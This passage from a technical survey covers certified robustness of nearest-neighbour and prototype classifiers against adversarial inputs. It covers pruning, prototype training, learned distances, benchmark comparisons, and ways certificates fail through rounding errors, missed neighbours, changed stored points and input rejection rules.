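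Their theorem states that an input has a radius of at least r − 2τ if it lies in a dense region where one label is clearly more likely throughout a ball of radius r + τ, for a small margin τ. This bound seems to be twice what the algorithm guarantees, because a kept point with the right label may be τ from the input and r from the closest kept point with the other label, and the half-gap can then be only (r − 2τ) / 2.

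For example, suppose inputs left of 0 have label A, inputs right of 0 have label B, and the B examples are twice as dense. With r = 1, step 4 keeps the B points and drops the A points between −1 and 0, which moves the decision boundary to −0.5. An input at −1.2 then has an exact radius of 0.7, but the theorem with τ = 0.1 gives 0.8. Running the algorithm with 2r in place of r fixes the problem.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri tested the method on three problems: separating two interlocking half-moons in the plane, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST images, and predicting the ages of abalones from seven measurements. They compared it with plain 1-NN and versions that also store adversarial examples under their correct labels. The pruned classifier was the most accurate at every attack size on the half-moons and the abalones. On the digits it did slightly worse than the others against small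 attacks and better against large ones. They had expected this, because 2,000 images are few for 784 dimensions. All these results come from attacks, so they are not certified accuracies.

### Adversarial pruning

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) objects that the 2018 method approaches the robustness of the Bayes optimal classifier, and that robustness may be poor. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2.2 on a line, with label B between 1 and 1.2 and label A everywhere else. The Bayes optimal classifier is always correct, but only 77% of inputs have a radius of at least 0.15, because all the B inputs and the A inputs next to them are closer than that to a label boundary. A classifier that always answers A is correct on 91% of inputs, and no attack can change its answer.

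*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) proposes adversarial pruning, which uses a finite training set to approximate the r-optimal classifier, the one that maximizes the share of inputs classified both correctly and robustly at radius r. The method removes the fewest training points needed to make any two remaining points with different labels at least 2r apart, then applies the nearest-neighbour rule to the rest.

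Finding those points is a graph problem called minimum vertex cover. The graph has an edge between every two differently labelled points that are less than 2r apart, and the task is to find the smallest set of points that touches every edge.

With two labels, every edge joins an A point to a B point, so the smallest cover has exactly as many points as the largest matching has edges, where a matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints. Standard algorithms find both in polynomial time. With three or more labels, finding the smallest cover is NP-hard in general, but a simple approximation repeatedly picks any remaining edge and removes both of its endpoints until no edges are left. This removes at most twice as many points as necessary, since every cover must contain at least one endpoint of each picked edge.

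In the small example, the possibly mislabelled B point added at (0, −1.2) cut the input's exact radius to 0.1. This point is 2.2 from A1 and 1.28 from A2, and all other pairs with different labels are at least 3.6 apart. With r = 1.5, the graph's only edges therefore join the added point to A1 and A2. Pruning removes only the added point, and the exact radius returns to 1.864.

With r = 1, only the edge to A2 remains, so removing either of its endpoints is optimal. If the algorithm removes A2, the mislabelled point stays and the radius remains 0.1. A larger r would have made the algorithm remove the mislabelled point here, but it also deletes more correctly labelled points.

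After pruning, every remaining training point has a radius of at least r. If a new input is at distance s from the closest remaining point, its distance to any remaining point with a different label is at least 2r − s, so the half-gap is at least r − s. Pruning therefore guarantees little for inputs far from all the remaining points.

Pruning reduces accuracy when it deletes correctly labelled examples. A genuine cluster of five B points among hundreds of A points looks just like a set of labelling errors. If pruning removes the cluster, the classifier labels every B input there as A, possibly with a large certified radius. Deleting points near a real class boundary also shifts that boundary, as in the example with unequal densities.

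How much pruning helps depends on how noisy the data are. In the image datasets discussed in the previous section, differently labelled images are already more than twice the usual attack size apart, except for a few examples that were removed. Pruning at that size would remove almost nothing, so it cannot solve the main problem for images, which is the large distance between images with the same label.

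*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* gives no performance guarantee for adversarial pruning, but *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* gives one for very large training sets. This guarantee covers both nearest neighbours and more general weighted votes.

A pruned set can still be large. *Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* thins it by considering the points one at a time and keeping a point only if it is at least some distance g from all those already kept. If g is at most the separation 2r, each dropped point has a kept point with its own label closer than g, so 1-NN still labels the whole pruned set correctly. Thinning reduces the radii, though. A dropped point's half-gap is only guaranteed to exceed (2r − g) / 2, which is r/2 for g = r and 0 for g = 2r. The method was designed to save memory and to bound errors on new data, and both require only correct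 labels.

### Training prototypes for larger radii

Pruning keeps a subset of the existing examples, whereas a nearest-prototype classifier can place its reference points anywhere. Training starts with a fixed number of prototypes per label and moves them to reduce a loss. Let d₊ be the distance from a training input to the closest prototype with the correct label, and d₋ the distance to the closest prototype with a wrong label.

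Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), the method behind the 2020 prototype classifiers in earlier sections, uses

GLVQ loss = (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

averaged over the training set. The loss lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the input is classified correctly.

Dividing by the sum of the two distances keeps the loss bounded, but it no longer ranks inputs by their radius. Distances of 1 and 4 give a loss of −0.6 and a half-gap of 1.5. Distances of 10 and 14 give a worse loss, −0.17, but a larger half-gap of 2.

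A triplet loss works on the distance gap directly. Saralajew and colleagues use

triplet loss = max(0, d₊ − d₋ + 2ε)

where ε is the radius one wants to certify. The loss is zero once the half-gap reaches ε, and otherwise equals twice the shortfall. With ε = 1.75, it is 0.5 for the distances 1 and 4, and zero for 10 and 14.

Saralajew and colleagues found that the GLVQ loss often gave better certificates than the triplet loss at almost every radius, though one would expect the opposite. They note that triplet losses can make training unstable, which is why GLVQ divides by the sum of the two distances. They also advise against stopping training when accuracy on unaltered images levels off, because certified robust accuracy keeps improving as long as the loss does.

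A loss that ignores the gap can produce a classifier that is accurate but not robust. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a probabilistic prototype method with cross-entropy. It correctly labels 98.3% of unaltered MNIST images, compared with 96.3% for GLVQ. Under l-infinity attacks of up to 0.3, its accuracy falls to zero, while GLVQ has a certified robust accuracy of 79.4%. The loss may not be the only cause, since the probabilistic method combines all the prototypes instead of using only the closest.

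Voráček and Hein train on the bisector bound instead of the half-gap. They choose the prototypes that maximise

average over training inputs of min(bisector bound, R)

where R is a cap on the radius. For a misclassified input they use a negative value, the bound on its distance to the region where its label would be correct. These inputs therefore also help to move the prototypes in the right direction.

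The cap stops training from giving a few inputs very large radii at the expense of the rest. Suppose one arrangement of prototypes gives two inputs radii of 1.6 each, and another gives them 0.2 and 4. Without a cap, the second arrangement has the higher average radius, 2.1 against 1.6. With R = 2, its average falls to 1.1, so training selects the first arrangement, which certifies both inputs at radius 1.58, while the second certifies only one.

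If misclassified inputs count as having radius zero, the average capped radius also equals the area under the curve of certified robust accuracy against radius, from 0 to R. The GLVQ loss has no such interpretation, because it rescales each input's gap by a different amount.

Since the bisector bound is cheap to compute, Voráček and Hein could train their prototypes in a few hours on a laptop.

### Learning the distance

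A different distance can enlarge the radii without moving any reference point. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* uses the matrix-based (Mahalanobis) distances described earlier, and chooses the matrix G to increase the radius of a nearest-neighbour classifier against ordinary l2 changes to the input. With M = GᵀG, the smallest l2 change that makes b as close as a is

(D_b² − D_a²) / (2‖M(b − a)‖)

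where D_a and D_b are the learned distances from the input to a and b. This is the earlier bisector formula for a linear network, with G as the network.

Suppose the input is (0, 0), with an A point at (1, 3) and a B point at (4, 0). Under Euclidean distance, the formula gives a radius of 6 / 8.485 = 0.707. If G removes the second coordinate, the radius becomes 15 / 6 = 2.5. As with embeddings, rescaling G leaves this radius unchanged but changes the half-gap in the learned distance. Training on that half-gap without a limit on G could therefore increase it just by scaling G up, without increasing the radius.

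The training algorithm, called ARML, repeats four steps:

1. Take a training point and leave it out of the reference set.
2. Pick at random one nearby point with the same label and one with a different label.
3. Compute the radius for this pair from the formula.
4. Adjust G to reduce a loss that falls as the radius grows.

Random pairs make training fast, but the radii they give are not certificates. The evaluation after training therefore uses the quadratic programs described earlier to compute exact 1-NN radii. The next table shows the resulting accuracies on MNIST, without pixel limits. NCA and LMNN are older methods for learning a distance, both designed for accuracy on unaltered inputs.

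| Distance | Unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 96.7% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 47.9% |
| NCA | 97.5% | 86.0% | 54.8% | 16.1% |
| LMNN | 96.8% | 35.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ARML | 97.6% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

Large margin nearest neighbor (LMNN) enlarges the margin measured in its learned distance. It can do so by magnifying small, reliable differences between the classes, which an attacker can erase with a small change to the input.

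ARML was at least as robust as the other distances at every radius tested on all six datasets, but its advantage over Euclidean distance varied widely. On Pendigits, which contains handwritten digits, robust accuracy at radius 0.2 rose only from 65.3% with Euclidean distance to 65.6% with ARML. On Splice, where Euclidean distance does badly even on unaltered inputs, it rose from 32.3% to 63.0% at the same radius.

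The certificates are much less informative for votes among 11 neighbours. On MNIST at radius 1.5, ARML has a certified robust accuracy of 46.3%, but an attack reduces its accuracy only to 89.1%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

### How trained prototypes compare with networks on digits

In 2022, Voráček and Hein compared their prototypes with five deterministically certified networks from work published between 2018 and 2022. The table gives results on MNIST at an l2 radius of 1.58, ordered by certified robust accuracy. The last column gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, which for the networks was found by attacking them.

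| Classifier | Unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes, capped bisector objective | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Prototypes, GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| GloRob network | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |
| OrthConv network | 98.1% | 61.0% | 75.5% |
| LocLip network | 96.3% | 55.8% | 78.2% |
| BCP network | 92.4% | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain 1-NN | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
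| CAP network | 88.1% | 44.5% | 67.9% |

Learning the prototypes raised robust accuracy by about 26 percentage points over plain 1-NN. The capped objective beat GLVQ by six points, but some of that gain may come from using 4,000 prototypes instead of 2,560.

Both prototype classifiers have higher certified robust accuracy than any network in the table, but the networks' certified figures are only lower bounds on their robust accuracy. The best prototype classifier is provably more robust than only two of the networks, BCP and CAP, because attacks reduce their accuracy below 73.0%. Voráček and Hein trained the OrthConv network themselves, tried 20 settings, and reported the best result from any stage of training, which should favour the network.

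One network with randomised smoothing reached 81.8% at radius 1.5, compared with 75.5% for the prototypes. At radius 2 the prototypes still had 56.1%, but the network certified nothing, probably because the number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be proved. A version with twice as much noise certified only 44.9% of images at radius 2, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 93.7%.

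Prototypes also do well when the attacker may choose the norm. Voráček and Hein allowed changes of up to 1 in l1, 0.3 in l2 or 0.1 in l-infinity, and counted an image only if it was safe against all three. Their Euclidean classifier has an exact robust accuracy of 85.8% under this test. For a network trained for it, certification shows a robust accuracy of at least 79.2% and attacks show at most 87.6%, so either classifier could be more robust.

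The networks were already well ahead of the prototype classifiers against larger l-infinity attacks in 2022. At radius 0.3, the best network certified 93.1% of MNIST images, compared with 80.8% for GLVQ prototypes and 78.7% for Voráček and Hein's. All three used l-infinity distance. At radius 0.4, a network certified 87.4% and the better prototype classifier certified 65.6%.

### Photographs

The prototypes' advantage in l2 disappears on CIFAR-10, where Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Voráček and Hein give these results at an l2 radius of 36/255:

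| Classifier | Unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain 1-NN | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Prototypes, GLVQ | 48.6% | 41.5% |
| Prototypes, capped bisector objective | 49.2% | 41.9% |
| GloRob network | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| LocLip network | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Another table in the same paper lists the same three robust accuracies for 1-NN and the prototypes at a radius of 0.1 instead of 36/255 (about 0.14). One of the radii must be wrong, but correcting it would not change the ranking.

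The capped objective barely improves on GLVQ here and does slightly worse at radius 0.25, with 36.4% against 37.9%. Richer prototypes help more. Saralajew and colleagues replaced the single points with 100-dimensional planes, one for each label, and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 59.5%. The half-gap bound alone certified 44.0% at radius 36/255, compared with 38.1% for their point prototypes under the same bound.

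Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant have since extended their lead over Voráček and Hein's pixel-based prototypes from about 19 percentage points to 36. The larger figure uses the 78.1% cited in the previous section, for a network that also trained on generated images. The MNIST ranking also dates from 2022 and does not include these newer networks.

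## Checking a certificate and using it on incoming inputs

The certified accuracies compared so far depend on the code that computed them. A bug that makes the radii too large also makes a classifier look more robust than its rivals, so a reviewer should check the code as well as the proof.

| Check | Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | The half-gap uses squared distances or cosine scores, which violate the triangle inequality | Attacks succeed inside the radius | Use true distances or angles |
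| Threat norm | The bisector formula divides by the threat norm instead of its dual | Tests in l2 pass, but l-infinity attacks succeed inside the radius | Use the dual norm |
| Units | The radius is in rescaled pixel values | Changing one original pixel by 0.1 registers as a change of another size | Convert to the original units |
| Wrong labels | Misclassified inputs keep a positive radius | Certified robust accuracy at a tiny radius exceeds ordinary accuracy | Count their radius as zero |
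| Ties | The program certifies a tied input | A point on the decision boundary gets a positive radius | Return zero |
| Search | The index misses the closest other-label point | A full scan finds a closer one | Scan every point, or use an index with a proven error bound |
| Rounding | Rounding errors enlarge the radius | Higher precision gives a smaller radius | Round every step in the safe direction |
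| Network | L comes from sampled pairs of inputs | A search finds a pair with a larger stretch | Use a proven upper bound |
| Attack | The attack's loss includes the Lipschitz penalty from training | Removing the penalty makes the attack stronger | Attack the classification loss alone |
| Several classifiers | The system follows whichever has the larger certificate | Its label changes inside the claimed radius | Use a sound combination rule |
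| Stored data | Someone changed the reference points after certification | A checksum of the data no longer matches | Recompute the radii |

A quick way to catch the larger errors is to compare the radius with the distance from the input to the closest stored point with another label, measured in the threat norm. Moving the input onto that point changes its label, so no valid radius exceeds this distance. In the small example the distance is 4, so the false radius of 7.5 from squared distances fails the test. The reviewer should compute the distance separately, from the original inputs, because the test would miss a scaling mistake that affected both numbers.

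When a program divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, the radius can be safely converted to the original units by multiplying it by the smallest deviation. With deviations of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, a rescaled radius of 1 becomes only 0.2 in the original units, because an attacker may change the first channel alone.

### Attacking the deployed classifier

An attack should go through the same code as real inputs, including the rescaling, the search index and the rule for ties. One label change inside a certified radius disproves the certificate.

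Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, disproved many certificates from published software in this way. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last. These changes cancel out, leaving the network's behaviour the same, but a bug made the software compute far too small a Lipschitz constant. The software reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. For 8,682 of the certified test images, Tobler and colleagues found an input within that radius that the network labelled differently.

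The reported accuracy was suspicious because the best result at this radius in the earlier MNIST comparison was 73.0%. The software also certified, at any radius, any input whose scores were all equal, which for a network is equivalent to certifying a tie in a distance-based classifier.

A failed attack does not prove that a certificate is correct. *SoundnessBench* (2024) shows this with 26 networks that contain 206 planted label changes. The networks are trained to give wrong labels at the planted points and to behave robustly almost everywhere else, so that standard attacks would miss these points. A tool that certifies a region containing one of them is wrong, even if no attack finds it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark of this kind because most hard test cases have no known answer, so nobody can tell whether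 a claim of safety is right when no tool can find a label change.

Nearest-prototype classifiers are easier to check because, for Euclidean distance, a reviewer can compute exact radii with the method of Voráček and Hein and confirm that no claimed radius is larger. Comparing the radii on a few hundred inputs shows whether the claims hold for those inputs, but it could miss a fault that affects only rare ones.

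A label change is also easy to plant by adding one stored point. In the small example, adding a B point at (0, −1.2) must reduce the reported half-gap from 1.5 to 0.1. If the program still reports 1.5, its search has missed the new point.

### When the search misses a neighbour

Large systems often use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which saves time by examining only some of the stored points. Suppose the nearest point with the same label is at distance 1 and the nearest with another label is at distance 4, but the search misses the second point and returns one at distance 5. The program then reports a radius of (5 − 1) / 2 = 2.0, although the true distances guarantee only (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5. If the input lies on the line segment between the same-label point and the missed point, moving it just over 1.5 towards the missed point changes the predicted label.

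People usually judge a search index by its recall, the average share of true neighbours it returns. High average recall isn't enough for a certificate, since one missed point can make a radius false. The index has to guarantee, for every query, that the returned distance is at most c times the true one. Dividing the returned other-label distance by c then gives a safe value:

certified radius = (returned other-label distance / c − same-label distance) / 2

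With c = 1.25, a returned distance of 5 means that the true distance is at least 4, so the radius is again 1.5. With c = 2, the radius is 0.75. The search must cover the points with other labels separately.

This radius applies to a classifier that always finds the true nearest neighbour. If the deployed classifier uses the approximate index to choose its labels too, it can return a point with another label even when a same-label point is closer. After a change of size e, the closest same-label point is at most s + e away, so the index returns something within c(s + e). Every other-label point is still at least t − e away. The label is therefore safe for any change smaller than

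(t − cs) / (1 + c)

For t = 4, s = 1 and c = 1.25, this gives 1.22. Both formulas follow from the triangle inequality and do not come from a published source.

Several popular indexes lack the guarantee that these formulas need. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, prove that the slow-preprocessing version of DiskANN has a constant error factor on data with limited intrinsic dimension. For the fast-preprocessing version, HNSW and NSG, they construct datasets on which reasonable accuracy takes time proportional to the number of stored points.

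Randomised indexes can also fail when an attacker learns from their answers. Locality-sensitive hashing, for example, uses random functions to group nearby points, and its standard guarantee assumes that queries do not depend on earlier answers. *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024) shows that, if the data contain a somewhat isolated point, an adaptive attacker can quickly find a query for which the index returns nothing even though a stored point is near.

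*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) defines a more suitable requirement. For any dataset and any attacker strategy, the probability of even one wrong answer in the whole sequence of queries must be at most δ. A certificate that relies on an index meeting this requirement can also fail with probability up to δ.

The simplest fix is a full scan, which for MNIST means computing 60,000 distances per input. But if the system still assigns labels through the approximate index, a radius from the full scan does not certify those labels.

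### When rounding breaks the proof

Computers store most numbers as floating-point values, which keep a limited number of digits. For example, suppose an input is at 10,000 on a line, with an A point at 9,999 and a B point at 10,004. The distances are 1 and 4, so the exact radius is 1.5.

Many programs compute the squared distance from x to w as x² − 2xw + w², which is fast for large batches. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so it stores 9,999² as 99,980,000 instead of 99,980,001. The squared distance to A comes out as 0 instead of 1, while the one to B is correctly 16. The program returns a radius of (4 − 0) / 2 = 2, which is false. Subtracting the coordinates before squaring avoids the error here.

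Errors are usually much smaller than this, but Jin and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit even tiny ones. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, moves the input by exactly the claimed radius, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. Rounding also affects the measured size of the change, so they counted successes in two ways. The looser count requires the size computed by ordinary software to be within the radius, and the stricter one requires a proven upper bound on the true size to be within it.

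| Classifier | Success rate, ordinary size | Success rate, proven size |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, highest of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| MNIST network certified by a mixed-integer solver | 15.83% | Not tested |
| MNIST network certified by bound propagation | 2.6% | Not tested |

Every rate should be zero if the certificates are sound. The linear results apply directly to prototypes, since a Euclidean classifier with one prototype for each of two labels has a flat boundary. Its bisector distance is therefore the exact radius, which leaves no room for rounding errors. The half-gap is usually smaller than the exact radius, so it leaves some room.

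Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small constant from every radius isn't a safe fix in general, because the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers and on how many operations the program performs. They constructed a linear classifier for which an attack succeeds even when the radius is reduced by 0.1.

They recommend interval arithmetic instead. The program replaces each number with an interval that is certain to contain the true value, rounding lower ends down and upper ends up, and reports the lower end of the final radius. For a half-gap, it subtracts the upper end of the same-label distance from the lower end of the other-label distance. Interval arithmetic reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

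Rounding the certificate conservatively does not account for rounding errors in the classifier itself. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that uses exact arithmetic throughout. For ordinarily trained networks running in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, an attack on certified test images found none.

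He then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly. But the added constant increased the rounding errors, and he found label changes within an l2 radius of 0.3 for 24 of the 9,549 certified images. Similarly, in the example on a line, shifting every point by 10,000 leaves the true distances unchanged but makes the computed ones less accurate.

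The result can also depend on the machine. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The order of operations also affects the result, and it can vary between runs on parallel hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour only in a chosen environment, and all the verifiers they tested missed this.

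For nearest-neighbour classifiers, a bound on the error of each computed distance is enough to give a safe radius. Suppose every computed distance is provably within η of its true value, both in the certificate and in the deployed classifier at every input the attacker can reach. The certificate's gap can then be too large by up to 2η, and the classifier's comparison after an attack can be off by up to another 2η. Subtracting 2η from half the computed gap therefore gives a safe radius. The value of η has to come from an analysis of the actual code and the range of its inputs, rather than being an arbitrary small constant.

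### When the stored points change

A distance-gap radius assumes that the reference points stay fixed. If someone inserts a point with another label at distance t from the input, the half-gap is at most (t − s) / 2, where s is the distance to the nearest point with the predicted label. An attacker who can place the point anywhere can put it right next to the input and change the prediction. Deleting the nearest point with the predicted label can also shrink the radius.

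When a legitimate new point with a different label is added, an input's new half-gap is the smaller of the old one and (t − s) / 2, where t is the input's distance to the new point and s is its distance to the nearest point with its predicted label. The program therefore computes only one new distance for each certified input.

*Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) certifies predictions against changes to the training data rather than to the input. Its certificate counts how many training examples an attacker may add, remove or modify, with no limit on how far a modified example moves. Each changed example can move one vote from the winning label to the runner-up, so, apart from ties, the prediction is safe while the number of changed examples is less than half the gap in votes. With 3,000 votes against 1,500, the prediction is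 safe for up to 749 changed examples. A 1-NN prediction has only one vote, so the certificate doesn't allow any changed examples.

Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbours in most of their k-NN experiments. They also studied a vote among all training points within a fixed distance, which lets them certify several test inputs together. Joint certification helps because an attacker may be able to change either of two predictions but not both with the same set of altered examples. With 1,000 altered examples on MNIST, it raised certified accuracy by 15.1%.

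Fan and Koutris (2022), in *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, consider inconsistent training data, such as two records that list different values for the same item. A repair removes just enough records to make the rest consistent, and a prediction is certified if every repair gives the same label. In their example, six records contain two conflicting pairs, which leaves four possible repairs. The same label gets two of the three nearest-neighbour votes in all four, so the prediction is certified without knowing which records are wrong.

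Fan and Koutris also count the repairs that produce each label. Certification and counting can both be solved in polynomial time for some kinds of consistency rule. For the others, certification is coNP-complete even with one neighbour, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist.

Neither kind of certificate allows any change to the input. For two labels and k = 2m − 1 neighbours, the ordered-distance bound extends to an attacker who changes the input and also inserts up to p other-label points, where p is less than m:

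certified radius = (t₍m−p₎ − s₍m₎) / 2

As before, s₍m₎ is the m-th smallest same-label distance. The inserted points supply p of the m votes the other label needs, so the attacker has to win only m − p from existing points. In the small example with k = 3, the radius is 0.882, the same as for the B point added earlier, but it now holds wherever the attacker puts the point. This extension also follows from the triangle inequality, not from a published result.

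### Accepting or rejecting an incoming input

A deployed system has access only to the input it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Suppose the attacker can make changes of size up to e. If the received input has a certified radius larger than e, the original input lies inside that radius, so the classifier gives both the same label. The system can then accept the prediction, because no such attack has altered the label.

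The argument requires the change from the original input to the received one to be as large as the change back. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives word insertion as an exception. If an attacker can only insert words, getting back to the original means deleting them, so the certificate for the received text must cover deletions.

Saralajew and colleagues turn this into a rule that rejects an input unless its half-gap exceeds ε. The rule catches every successful attack of size up to ε, but it also rejects unaltered inputs that lie near a decision boundary. On MNIST with an l-infinity ε of 0.3, it falsely rejects 20% of the test images. Many of these look ambiguous. Most of the rejected nines, for example, are close to a prototype for four.

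The false rejection rate varies a lot between classifiers. The next table gives the share of correctly classified images that the rule would reject, calculated from published accuracies and certified robust accuracies. All rows but one use the half-gap.

| Images | Prototypes | Norm and ε | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Points | l-infinity, 0.3 | 18% |
| MNIST | Points | l2, 1.58 | 64% |
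| MNIST | Points, with exact radii | l2, 1.58 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Points | l-infinity, 8/255 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Points | l2, 36/255 | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100-dimensional planes | l2, 36/255 | 26% |

The first figure is slightly lower than 20% because it leaves out misclassified images, most of which the rule probably rejects too. Exact radii cut the rejections at 1.58 by more than half but take longer to compute, so a system might use them only for inputs that fail the half-gap test.

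An attacker can still force rejections. A change of size e can reduce the half-gap by e, so an original input needs a half-gap above 2e to guarantee acceptance after any allowed change. The small example has a half-gap of 1.5. With ε = e = 0.7, the system accepts the input and returns A after any allowed change. With ε = e = 1, it accepts the unaltered input but may reject an altered version.

For classifiers whose certificates take a lot of computation, Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a quicker test, which they calibrate on unaltered inputs. The test limits how often the system accepts a changed label on average, for instance to 5% of future inputs. On ImageNet photographs at an l2 radius of 0.14, it accepted 56% of images using 51 passes through the network, compared with 70% using 2,000 passes for randomised smoothing. An average limit is weaker than a radius for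 each input, because it doesn't rule out an error on any particular input. The half-gap takes so little computation that replacing it with such a test would save little, unless the distances are between smoothed embeddings.

### Accepted inputs can still be wrong

An accepted input has the same label as its original, but the classifier may have mislabelled both. The rule also does not protect against changes larger than ε, even if a person would not notice them. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) presents an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes to an input so that the classifier gives it a wrong label with a large certified radius. One altered ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.24 under its wrong label, compared with 0.13 for the original.

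The same thing happens with nearest neighbours when an attacker submits a copy of a stored point. In the small example, moving the input from (0,0) to B1 changes it by 4. The classifier then predicts B with a half-gap of 1.80, larger than the original 1.5. Both certificates are valid, since the change is larger than both radii.

Inputs unlike any stored example can also have very large radii. At (1000, 0), the small classifier predicts B with a half-gap of 1.50 and a bisector bound of about 830. The closest stored point is 996 away, and no two stored points are more than 9.1 apart. The prediction is stable there only because the decision boundary is far away.

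A separate limit on the distance to the closest reference point would reject this input. The limit should allow for the attacker, who can change that distance by up to e in either direction. The limit would not reject the copy of B1, because it lies exactly on a stored point.
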